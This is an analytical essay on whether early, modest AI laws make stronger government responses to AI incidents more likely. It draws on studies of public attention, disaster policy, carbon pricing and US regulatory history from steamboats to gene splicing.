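A legislature usually has to wait for its next session to pass anything, and public attention fades long before then. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people named each Atlantic hurricane on Twitter between 2009 and 2019. For a typical damaging storm, 90 percent of the year's mentions came within one to four days. Hurricane Harvey, the most discussed of them, took 15 days to reach 90 percent.

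Hurricane Maria killed more than 3,000 people in 2017, but its daily mentions peaked at roughly a tenth of Hurricane Irma's, probably in part because it struck Puerto Rico and the study counted only posts in English. Maria's mentions took 175 days to reach 90 percent of their total, because the crisis on the island continued. An AI incident that stays unresolved, such as a copied model that nobody can find and delete, might therefore hold attention longer than one that ends the same day, even if the second did more damage.

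Category 5 storms, the strongest, also got 4.6 times as much attention as category 1 storms that killed as many people and did as much damage. The official category itself may have caused some of this difference. If so, a law that gave AI incidents official severity ratings could make people take the worst ones more seriously. But forecasts of a powerful storm also frighten people before it arrives, and AI incidents may have no equivalent warning.

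Earlier events can make people notice the next one sooner. People were discussing Hurricane Irma long before it reached land, and Arnold and colleagues think this was because Hurricane Harvey had caused such destruction a few weeks earlier. How long attention lasts also varies between terrorist attacks. *Terrorist attacks sharpen the binary perception of "Us" vs. "Them"* (2022) reports that attention returned to near its earlier level within three weeks of the attacks in Brussels in 2016 and at London Bridge in 2017. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, it fell more slowly and then rose again in the third week.

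Yet gun bills were still more numerous in the year after a shooting, long after most people had stopped posting about it. Legislative windows therefore seem to outlast public interest, perhaps because campaigners and legislators who already cared about the issue keep working on it. Governments can respond much faster when officials already have the power to act. Luca and colleagues contrast state legislatures with presidents, who can send disaster relief or order a military strike within days. For AI, this is a strong reason to distinguish an early law that lets an agency suspend a training run from one that only lets it collect reports. After a shock, an agency that can only collect reports must wait for legislators to give it new powers, and by then the public may have lost interest.

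The attention studies show how little time a government may have to act before public attention fades. None of them compared places with different laws, so they cannot show whether governments with an existing agency use that time better.

### Disasters and national policy in 85 countries

In a study of 85 countries, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) found that the ones hit by unusually bad disasters did not improve their policies more than the others. The study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, suggests that disasters do not reliably produce reform.

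They measured policy with countries' self-assessments under the Hyogo Framework, a 2005 international agreement on reducing the risk from natural disasters. Each government rated its progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. The researchers subtracted each country's average score for 2007–2011 from its average for 2011–2015, then checked whether the change was larger in countries that had suffered more in the earlier period.

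The study counted disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses, and compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries, because twenty storm deaths over a few years would be high for Australia but very low for Bangladesh. It drew its baselines from a database of 10,976 disasters between 1970 and 2011, and repeated the analysis with baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years.

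Most countries reported some progress, but those with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not report more than others. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. This held across income levels and types of disaster, with few exceptions. Japan's losses in 2007–2011 were 3.4 times its long-term average, mostly because of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and its score did not change. Chile's losses were about 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

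The result is a useful warning against assuming that repeated disasters add up to reform, but the timing of its measurements is a serious weakness. Change is measured from a country's score for 2007–2011, so if a country suffered a disaster in 2008 and reformed its policies in 2009, the reform would raise its starting score. The country would then appear not to have reformed, or even to have declined if it later slipped back. Governments also scored themselves, and the average changes were small, between 0.15 and 0.25 points in each of the five policy areas. A single dramatic law could easily fail to show up on a scale of general preparedness.

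Nohrstedt and colleagues checked whether a country's starting position mattered. Countries that began with high scores responded to disasters no differently from those that began with low ones. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether existing policy makes a government more responsive, and it supports neither side. But the test bears only indirectly on AI. A high score meant that a government thought it was well prepared, whereas the claim about early AI laws concerns whether it has already established a right to regulate. All 85 countries were also reporting under the same international agreement, so there was no comparison group without a precedent. And the researchers looked for better preparation, which is much less drastic than banning a technology.

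### Countries that had already chosen a direction

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 showed many governments the same danger at the same moment, so the differences between their responses must have come mostly from the countries themselves. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* compared these responses and tried to separate the effect of the accident from changes in electricity markets, financing and the price of competing fuels. Safety requirements rose around the world, but some countries abandoned nuclear power while others expanded it.

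*NEA Report Examines Impact Of Fukushima On Global Energy Policies* (Dalton, 2017) summarises the Nuclear Energy Agency's finding that governments committed to nuclear power before the Fukushima accident generally stayed committed, while those already planning to phase it out did so faster. Outside Japan, the agency could attribute little lasting change in energy policy directly to the accident, although forecasts of future nuclear capacity fell.

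The Fukushima accident seems to have brought forward a choice Germany was already inclined to make. After the accident, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors at once and scheduled the other nine to close within a decade. PBS Frontline's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global “Nuclear Renaissance”?* notes that the country had already decided to move to new sources of energy, and that much of the opposition to nuclear power there dated back to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

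For AI, this is mildly encouraging about early measures that point towards a halt, but much less so about early measures in general. Countries with reactors already had safety regulators, and almost everywhere these responded to Fukushima promptly but modestly, mostly by making the rules stricter while the reactors kept running. Closing the industry depended on something more, and the most obvious candidate is that voters and politicians had already turned against it.

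The comparison is too weak to establish even that reading. The same public opposition could have produced both Germany's earlier plans and its response to the accident, in which case the plans may have made no difference. And because every country with many reactors had a regulator, the comparison can't show what effect the regulators had.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether an early law makes a government respond more strongly, researchers would need to compare similar shocks in places with and without one. They would also need to know how often each group passes strict laws when nothing has happened. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

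| | Strict laws per 100 quiet years | Strict laws per 100 years after a shock | Extra laws | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early law | 10 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| Early law | 20 | 32 | 12 | 60% |

Places with an early law passed 32 strict laws in the years after a shock, compared with 15 elsewhere. But they also passed twice as many in quiet years, perhaps because their voters worry more about the problem, so the post-shock totals alone don't show that the early law doubled the response. The shock added 12 laws in places with an early law and 5 elsewhere, which still looks like a large difference. The difference almost disappears when measured proportionally, as in the model of gun laws.

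Nobody appears to have published this comparison for gun laws, even though the data exist. A rough calculation from the margins of error for tightening laws suggests that only a very large difference would be detectable, even if the shootings were split evenly between states with and without the early law. If a shooting had no effect on tightening laws in states without the early law, it would have to increase them by nearly 80 percent in states with it for the difference to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. AI offers even less data, because serious incidents are much rarer than mass shootings and only a few states have laws on frontier AI.

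An AI incident would also probably alarm the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected states for measuring the incident's effect. Researchers could still compare how much states with and without an early law changed afterwards. They would have to account for the reasons some states already had the law, which is why narrow votes and vetoes are useful.

Reporting laws also complicate these studies because they change how many incidents people know about. Suppose two states each have ten incidents, one of them serious, and each passes a strict law in response to the serious one. The state with a reporting law records all ten, while the other learns only of the serious one. A researcher who divided laws by recorded incidents would find that the first state responded to 10 percent of its incidents and the second to 100 percent, and might conclude that the reporting law had made the government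 complacent. Counting only incidents that became public everywhere would avoid this mistake but leave even fewer cases to study.

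## Statistical studies of whether weak laws are followed by strong ones

Researchers have compared ordinary lawmaking, with no shock involved, in places with and without early laws. They have tested whether American states were more likely to restrict smoking after their cities had done so, and whether countries with many mild climate policies were more likely to put a price on carbon.

The main difficulty is *selection bias*, because places that pass weak laws may already be the most inclined to pass strong ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are worried about a problem. Of the worried states, 80 percent pass a weak law and 40 percent later pass a strong one. Of the other 50, 20 percent pass a weak law and 5 percent later pass a strong one. Within each group, states are equally likely to pass a strong law whether or not they passed a weak one. Yet across all 100 states, 33 percent of those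 with a weak law end up with a strong one, compared with 12 percent of the rest. Researchers can try to adjust for worry, but they can usually measure it only roughly.

### Smoking laws in cities and states

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, tested two opposite predictions. Under a *snowball effect*, each local law makes a state law more likely, because state legislators see that the policy works and is popular. Under a *pressure valve effect*, which is a form of substitution, local laws make a state law less likely, because the people who most wanted action get it where they live and stop campaigning.

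The study covered laws passed between 1975 and 2000 by the fifty states and by cities with more than 50,000 residents. These laws restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or sales of single cigarettes and other packages that make it easier for young people to buy tobacco. For each type of law, the researchers recorded every year whether each state without the law passed it, and they dropped a state from that part of the analysis once it had. This left 2,256 observations. They then estimated how a state's chance of passing a law varied with the share of its population already covered by local laws.

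On average, local laws had no clear effect. Shipan and Volden had expected this, because the two effects could cancel out. The results changed when they took account of how professional each legislature was, meaning how well it paid its members, how many staff it employed and how long it met. The estimates for restaurants show the pattern most clearly:

| Legislators' yearly salary | Yearly chance of a state law if no city has one | Yearly chance if local laws cover half the population |
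|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Over a decade, a chance of 2 percent a year amounts to 18 percent, while 16 percent a year amounts to 83 percent. Shipan and Volden suggest that full-time legislators with capable staff have time to study local laws and turn them into state ones, and can respond to restaurant owners who fear losing smokers to the next town and want the same rule everywhere. Part-time legislators are more likely to conclude that the cities have dealt with the problem. On a broader index of professionalism, the pressure valve was stronger in just over half of the states, and the two effects roughly balanced in about a third.

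Health groups mattered too, though the evidence is less consistent. In separate analyses of the three kinds of law, their strength made a clear difference only for cigarette sales. Where they were not among the state's 20 most influential lobbies, local laws covering another 10 percent of the population reduced the odds of a state law by 56 percent. Where they were among the top ten, the same increase raised the odds by about 16 percent.

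Shipan and Volden tried to remove selection bias by controlling for the number of smokers, tobacco production, lobbying, political ideology, party control and health spending. If these controls missed some of the public's dislike of smoking, the study would probably exaggerate the snowball effect, in which local laws make a state law more likely, because that dislike would encourage both cities and states to act. This error therefore can't easily explain the pressure valve effect, in which local laws make a state law less likely. But campaigners often worked on cities because the tobacco industry was weaker there. If they did so mainly where the state legislature seemed very unlikely to act, local laws would be common in states unlikely to pass their own, even if the local laws had no effect on the state's decision. The lobbying controls only partly correct for this, because they use 1994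 data and the study covers 26 years.

The study also counted any state restriction, including one that only required a nonsmoking section. It tested whether laws spread from cities to states, not whether they got stricter. Some state laws even barred cities from passing tougher rules.

The closest parallel in AI policy is the spread of state laws to Congress. Members of Congress work full time and have large staffs, which makes a snowball effect more likely, but Shipan and Volden expected national action mainly where active national groups build on their victories in the states. Campaigners who stopped after winning in California would lose that advantage. Debate alone can also reduce the pressure to pass laws. The Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could* describes a 2015 study in which McCann, Shipan and Volden found that national debate made states with less professional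 legislatures and weak health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would act.

### Removing the barriers to a carbon price

Climate policy offers a better test of whether mild measures lead to strict ones. Many economists think a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for their emissions, is the cheapest way to cut them, but it is hard to pass because people notice the cost. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, point out that leaders such as California and the European Union sequenced their policies, first supporting clean technology, which made it cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further cuts. This support could also waste money on favoured companies or lock in poor technology.

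Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues worked out the argument in more detail in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017) and published it in a journal as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They list four barriers to strict policy. Cutting emissions may cost too much. Established industries may lose from it while no organised group gains. Agencies may lack the skill, legal authority or public trust to run the policy. Other countries may do nothing, so that polluting businesses move there. An early policy is useful if it weakens one of these barriers without strengthening another.

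In Pahle and colleagues' model, the tightest barrier limits how strict a policy can be. Suppose cost allows a policy of level 3, weak agencies allow level 5 and foreign competition allows level 6. If subsidies raise the cost limit from 3 to 8, the government can still go only to level 5, because its agencies are too weak to go further. The expected-cost model gives more reason for optimism, because its costs add up and reducing any of them lowers the threshold. If Pahle and colleagues are right, an AI reporting law that builds a capable agency won't bring a halt to training any closer as long as competition with other countries is the tightest barrier.

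AI reporting laws also have no equivalent of the solar industry, which gains when the government penalises coal. Few companies would gain from a halt to AI training.

Pahle and colleagues illustrate their argument with Germany and California, which they chose because both were unusually advanced in climate policy. Successful cases can show how a sequence might work but not how often similar first steps lead nowhere. The researchers acknowledge that a proper test would have to show that a barrier existed, that the earlier policy weakened it and that a stricter policy passed as a result, which they call very challenging in practice. *Starting low, reaching high*, a later paper by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, found sequencing in European Union climate and energy policy, where cost controls and compensation for reluctant participants may have helped.

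### Testing the sequence across countries

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, looked for the same pattern in 37 large economies and other major emitters, 15 of which had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. They sorted climate policies into eight types, such as regulations, subsidies and public information, and six sectors, such as transport and buildings. They then scored each country by how many of the 48 combinations of type and sector it had used.

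In 12 of the 15 countries, carbon pricing tended to come after every other type of policy. The average time between a country's first use of other combinations and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the European Union countries to 18 in Canada. Slowly rising public concern could also produce this order, so it doesn't show that the early policies helped bring about carbon pricing.

Countries had used an average of 29.5 combinations when they adopted a carbon price. Those without one averaged 19.7 in 2015, the average year of adoption. The researchers also paired each adopter with a random country that had no price yet, repeated this 1,000 times and found an average gap of 11.12 combinations. This shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but random pairing doesn't correct for selection bias, because it can match a rich oil importer with a poor oil exporter.

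A further analysis tried to account for such differences. Before adjustment, each extra combination was associated with about 11 percent higher odds of having a carbon price. With controls for income, education, corruption and reserves of coal, oil and gas, the figure fell to about 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from roughly −2 to +12 percent, so early policies might have no effect or an effect as large as the unadjusted figure.

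Part of the link could also arise because climate policies and carbon prices both became more common over the 33 years studied. The analysis includes every year for each of the 36 countries, even the years after a country had adopted its carbon price, whereas Shipan and Volden removed a state once it had acted.

Plans for a strict policy may also cause the mild ones that come before it. A government that already plans a carbon price, for example, might first subsidise clean technology so that the price will hurt less. Linsenmeier and colleagues include this possibility in their causal diagram and do not treat the link between mild and strict policies as necessarily causal.

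Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, averaged across the whole economy. This finding is the closest to the claim that early measures permit stronger ones, but it rests on only 15 countries and weakens when the researchers leave some of them out. Five of the 15 joined the same European Union trading scheme, so the sample contains only 11 separate decisions. Japan was an exception to the pattern, since it had many policies but chose a low price.

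The sample also leaves out Finland, Poland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, which all adopted carbon prices between 1990 and 1992, because the records of their other policies were incomplete. If these countries had few earlier policies, they would be important counterexamples. Later adopters seem to have needed fewer early policies than countries like France did in 2003, perhaps because clean technology had become cheaper and governments could copy one another. Some of the largest emitters had used nearly every other type of policy and still had no national carbon price. Adopting many mild measures therefore doesn't guarantee that a country will adopt a strict one, and the data don't show whether the mild measures are needed first.

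### Sequences that stalled or went backwards

Linsenmeier and colleagues count Australia among the countries without a carbon price, which was correct in 2020. But Australia had introduced one in 2012. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, promised to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed it (Logg-Scarvell, 2025, *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada*). A study that counts only the carbon prices still in force misses countries that introduced one and later repealed it.

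Canada was one of the 15 adopters. Its federal carbon price began at C$20 a ton in 2019 and reached C$80 in April 2024, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next*. Each yearly increase gave opponents another chance to protest, and the government ended the charge on consumers' fuel in April 2025. The separate scheme for industry survived, and Logg-Scarvell notes that most big businesses had come to accept it. A planned series of increases can turn the public against a policy even while the companies it regulates get used to it.

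The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tested whether subsidies create political defenders. It offered large tax credits for clean energy, and much of the investment went to Republican districts. In January 2025, *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 Republican representatives who might oppose full repeal, partly because of the money their districts received. That summer, Congress repealed many of the law's climate policies. According to Breakthrough Journal's *After the Green Vortex*, 14 Republicans still in the House had signed a letter asking to keep the credits, and all 14 voted for the budget package that would repeal them. The investments may have protected some of the law, since Congress did not repeal all of it, but they did not create the dependable supporters its designers wanted.

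*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compares 2024 election votes in counties that received investment because of Biden's climate law with votes in similar counties that did not. This handles selection bias better than the carbon-price study does, because it compares changes over time in matched places, though companies still decided where to build. The law was well placed to win support because it offered quick benefits at little direct cost. Yet its political returns were limited, according to the description of Shift Key's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed* (2026), an interview with Alexander Gazmararian, one of the researchers.

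Many people may not have known what the law did. The New Republic reports a survey in which only 35 percent of voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about it.

Governments can also tighten their targets faster than their policies. Nascimento, den Elzen and colleagues, in *Comparing the Sequence of Climate Change Mitigation Targets and Policies*, examined 25 countries in 2023 and found that almost a quarter had announced tougher emissions targets without adopting policies strong enough to meet their original ones. Counting only targets would therefore overstate progress towards stricter policy.

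Governments have mostly expanded climate policy in recent decades, so these failures are not typical (Schaub 2024). But even a sequence that continues as planned may leave the hardest decision until later. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026) compares starting with subsidies and starting with penalties in a computer model of the American economy. To reach the same long-term cuts, a government that began with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later. A legislature that treats the subsidies as a replacement for the penalties will therefore miss its goal.

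### Slow tightening and sudden action

The smoking and carbon-price studies measure change over years or decades, a scale on which policy can look very smooth. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (2026) finds that the average strictness of environmental policy in European countries rose in almost a straight line. Averaging exaggerates the smoothness, since a sudden change in one country barely moves the average, but the steady rise fits a process that depends on negotiated targets and administrative routine.

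Where early climate policies worked, they did so by making technology cheaper and giving new industries time to grow. In the expected-cost model, these changes gradually lower C, the cost of acting, and K, political resistance. But a government facing an AI emergency might have only weeks to act, and the studies don't measure what happens when p, the perceived chance of catastrophe, suddenly rises.

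Either kind of change could easily happen without the other. Laws might become steadily stricter for twenty years without giving anyone the power to stop a training run on short notice. Or a weak law might lead to no stronger laws in normal times and still be valuable in a crisis. After Australia repealed its carbon price, officials quietly prepared the Safeguard Mechanism, which set emissions limits for large polluters, but the government left it unused for fear of another backlash. A new government took office in 2022 and strengthened it into the country's main climate policy. A study that ended in 2021 would have recorded the scheme as a weak policy that was not followed by a stronger one.

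## History of national regulation: steamboats, drugs, cars, chemicals and gene splicing

Officials can leave a weak law unused for years and then turn it into a strong one, as Australia did with the Safeguard Mechanism. Historians can study why this happens by following one law for decades to see who revived it, who blocked it and what they wanted, which yearly counts of laws can't show. In five American cases, an early rule was followed by either a stronger law or a long failure to pass one. These cases can't show how often early rules matter, because people remember them largely for how they ended.

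### Steamboats

Early steamboats often blew up. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, a bill to regulate boilers failed in Congress, and an appeal from President Andrew Jackson in 1833 achieved nothing. In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* burst near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Senate had already passed a bill, and the House now did the same. By July the United States had its first federal safety law.

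The law was weak. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) explains that a shipowner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 to check the boat and $5 to check the boilers. The law did not define a safe boiler. Inspectors competed for the fees, and an owner whose boat passed through several districts could choose the most lenient inspector. Captains and engineers who caused deaths through negligence could be charged with manslaughter, but in ten years prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine, and six of those convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled. The law also required boats to steer with iron rods or chains, which made them so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843.

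Congress passed a much stronger law in August 1852, 33 days after the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson and at least 70 people died. The law required salaried inspectors to test every boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure and to license pilots and engineers. A board of supervising inspectors oversaw the inspectors' work.

The historian John Burke argued in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) that exploding steamboats changed Americans' minds about whether the federal government could control private business. If he was right, Congress established the principle with the 1838 act and learned from the act's failure what else to do. Parts of the 1852 act do seem to be fixes for known problems. In 1848 the commissioner of patents reported that judges lived too far from the ports to know the inspectors, and that hardly anyone understood both hulls and engines.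 The 1852 act provided separate inspectors for hulls and engines.

Mashaw doubts that the 1838 act established the principle that Congress could regulate steamboats. He cites a study of the congressional debates that found no constitutional objection to either act. If few people doubted that Congress had this power, the 1838 act had little doubt to remove. Congress also didn't need the 1838 act to learn about pressure tests, since a House committee had proposed them in 1832.

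The explosions would also have kept up the pressure on Congress by themselves. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimated how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers. Its figures imply 14 explosions in 1838 and 16 in 1852, although people travelled more than three times as far in 1852. The risk per mile had fallen by two-thirds as mechanics improved the engines, but newspapers reported the explosions and not the rate per mile. The paper found no sign that the 1838 act had made boilers safer, but the 1852 act was associated with a drop of about 65 percent in explosions per mile, beyond what the existing trend would have produced.

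Steamboat passengers could see that boats were still exploding, which may have kept a useless safety law from making them complacent. The failure of an AI reporting law would be much less visible.

The best evidence that the 1838 law helped bring about the 1852 act is financial. Western shipowners disliked paying for inspections and wanted the government to pay instead. Without the 1838 law, they would have had no inspection fees to escape. The 1852 act gave them what they wanted and also dropped a rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. In the expected-cost model, the weak 1838 law had lowered K, political resistance, by giving part of the industry a reason to want a different law. East coast owners still tended to oppose the change.

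In 1874 a Senate committee cited the two acts as proof that Congress could regulate every kind of transport between states. Its report began the process that led to federal regulation of the railways. This is a clear case of regulation spilling over from one industry to another, but it came 36 years after the first steamboat act.

### Drugs

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated medicines and false labels, but companies could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover claims about what a drug could cure. Congress amended the act the next year to cover those claims, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. They failed to convict the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that people with diabetes took in place of insulin.

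Work on replacing the 1906 act began in 1933 and took five years. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers recalls drafting the new law with others for the Department of Agriculture, which then contained the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two of his observations support the view that a weak law hinders a strong one. He wrote that the public had not known how little protection the 1906 act gave, and that the department told the drafters to keep the existing system, in which officials pursued violations after the event. Cavers thought that licensing would protect people far better, if it were feasible, but that Congress would never have accepted it.

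The industries assumed that some law would pass. According to Cavers, they aimed to keep it narrow while persuading the public that it was acceptable, which made substitution a deliberate tactic. Lawyers for the drug trade wrote rival bills, and Cavers feared that Congress would choose one of them.

In autumn 1937, a company in Tennessee sold a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and staff had checked only the mixture's taste, smell and appearance. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the number of deaths at 105. The FDA sent nearly all of its 239 field staff to recover the medicine, although selling a toxic drug was not illegal. Officials could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant a solution in alcohol,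 and it contained no alcohol.

Senator Royal Copeland, who had sponsored the original bill, soon proposed requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate passed his proposal without debate in May 1938, and Congress included a version of it in the larger bill a month later. This limited kind of licensing had seemed out of reach in 1933 but now met almost no resistance.

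In Daniel Carpenter's account, which the magazine Asterisk summarises, the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the 1938 drug law, and newspapers gave the poisoning deaths limited coverage. The agency had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time, and its officials used the deaths to argue for a "governmental licensing system", a phrase that Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* quotes in its review of a book by Carpenter. The FDA's own history, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, however, gives public outcry a large part in getting the bill through. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes this as the standard story about regulation, in which something dreadful happens, the public is outraged and politicians pass a law.

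Cavers partly supports both accounts. He called the deaths "directly responsible" for the new provision, but he noted that the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. If the public had barely heard of the bill, someone else had to connect it with the deaths.

An early law and an agency were not enough to make a disaster change policy. In 1930, when the 1906 act and the agency were both in place, a contaminated ginger extract that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition paralysed thousands of Americans. A victims' association claimed 30,000 members. Yet *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that policy did not change, and that neighbours and even some victims blamed the victims' own irresponsibility. In 1937, by contrast, a bill was already waiting in Congress, and the people who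 died had been taking medicine. The early law and agency still helped, because without them nobody would have had 239 people to track down the bottles, or a draft law that needed only one more section.

The deaths did not end all opposition either. Lawmakers acted on the danger that the poisoning had made obvious, but they bargained over everything else as before. In March 1938, months later, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, as many makers of patent medicines wanted. Apple growers, who objected to limits on pesticide residue, then nearly won a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a regulation across the country.

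The next disaster happened mostly abroad. In Europe and elsewhere, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Under the 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. From 1960, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept objecting to thalidomide and asking for better evidence that it was safe. When Americans learned in July 1962 what her objections had prevented, they revived a drug bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had struggled to pass. The resulting law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

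Existing law had already kept thalidomide off the market, and a requirement to prove effectiveness would not have done so, because the drug worked as a sedative. FDA officials and their allies won new powers because this success made people trust the agency. The bill came out of Kefauver's hearings on high drug prices, not from the FDA, which is the best objection to Carpenter's account. But Congress dropped Kefauver's main proposals on prices and kept the ones that strengthened the agency, which fits the account rather well.

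### Cars

Los Angeles had notorious smog by the 1940s, and in 1960 California created a board to certify pollution controls for cars. State law required controls once the board had approved at least two working devices. The carmakers said they could not clean up exhaust before the 1967 models. In 1964 the board approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then said they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

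Congress authorised federal limits on car exhaust in 1965. Two years later it barred every state except California from setting its own. In 1970 it ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 percent within five or six years, a cut no existing technology could achieve at a reasonable price. The companies won several delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The 1970 law was a large-scale response, and no single disaster had prompted it.

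In "Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution" (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian offered an explanation for why carmakers accepted the first federal laws. Environmental groups were too weak in 1965 to force a national law on the industry. But several states were considering their own rules, and a company that builds cars for the whole country has much to lose from differing state rules. The carmakers therefore stopped opposing federal regulation and asked for a single standard.

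Suppose, using invented numbers, that meeting a national standard costs a carmaker $100 million a year, and that each state with a different standard costs it $30 million. With three such states, the company pays $90 million and has no reason to want a federal law. A fourth state raises the total to $120 million, and the company's lobbyists switch from opposing a federal law to supporting one.

Here, early rules in a few places clearly lowered K for a national law, but only for the uniform, fairly mild law the industry wanted. Once Congress had overridden the other states, the threat that had made carmakers willing to negotiate was mostly gone. Technology companies that ask Congress to preempt state AI laws may be making the same calculation.

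Elliott and his colleagues did not think defensive support for federal law explained the 1970 act. By then the public cared a great deal about pollution, and some 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day that April. President Richard Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival in the next election, each tried to look tougher on pollution than the other, and neither could risk weakening the bill.

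The earlier laws on car exhaust still shaped what a tough bill would contain. By 1970 officials had tested exhaust for years and tailpipe standards were familiar, so politicians who wanted to be strict could simply demand a bigger cut in emissions. But Congress passed many environmental laws in the following years, some of them in fields with much weaker precedents, so it would very probably have regulated cars even without the earlier laws. If so, those laws affected the form of the response, and perhaps its speed, more than whether it happened.

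### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals but let about 62,000 already in use stay on the market without a review. To restrict one of them, the agency had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome way to address that risk.

The EPA struggled to ban even asbestos, which causes cancer. It spent ten years and compiled some 45,000 pages of evidence before it banned almost all uses in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban. The judges agreed that asbestos was dangerous but held that the agency had not properly considered milder measures. They also objected that banning asbestos in pipe, shingles and roof coatings would have made companies spend $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives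 over 13 years. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the act for a quarter of a century.

Congress changed the test in 2016. The agency now ignores cost when it decides whether a chemical is too risky, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies still imported.

This looks like a weak law blocking strong action. Judges used the 1976 law's wording to strike down the ban, and legislators who were asked for a new law could answer that one already existed. Even after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress did not fix the law. In 1986 it required American plants to tell the public which hazardous chemicals they stored and released, but it left the EPA's burden of proof unchanged.

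Yet without the act of 1976, the EPA would have had no general power to ban asbestos. Congress had used the same act to ban PCBs, a toxic insulating fluid, and the agency had relied on it in 1978 to prohibit most aerosol propellants that damage the ozone layer. The agency could also have rewritten its analysis after 1991 and tried again. By then lawsuits and public fear, which had little to do with the act, had cut American use of asbestos by more than 90 percent from its peak, so a ban would have averted less harm and r in the model was lower.

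I think the obstruction was real, but it came from the burden of proof Congress wrote into the law, not from the law being early or modest. A short law in 1976 could have been just as modest and still been far more useful in 1989 if it had let the agency demand evidence from manufacturers.

The deadlock over chemicals ended in a way that resembles the history of car regulation. From the 2000s, California, Washington, Maine and other states passed their own rules on chemicals, and the European Union required companies to supply safety data. Chemical manufacturers then supported a stronger federal law, partly because it would limit what the states could do and partly because customers no longer trusted the old system. The big meatpackers had made a similar choice in 1906. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted their customers, they accepted federal inspection on the condition that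 taxpayers paid for the inspectors.

### Gene splicing

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium with new genes might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to each experiment's risk.

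The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research on gene splicing, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited the most dangerous experiments. A laboratory that broke them could lose its funding. But they did not bind private companies that took no federal money, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field. None passed that year or the next.

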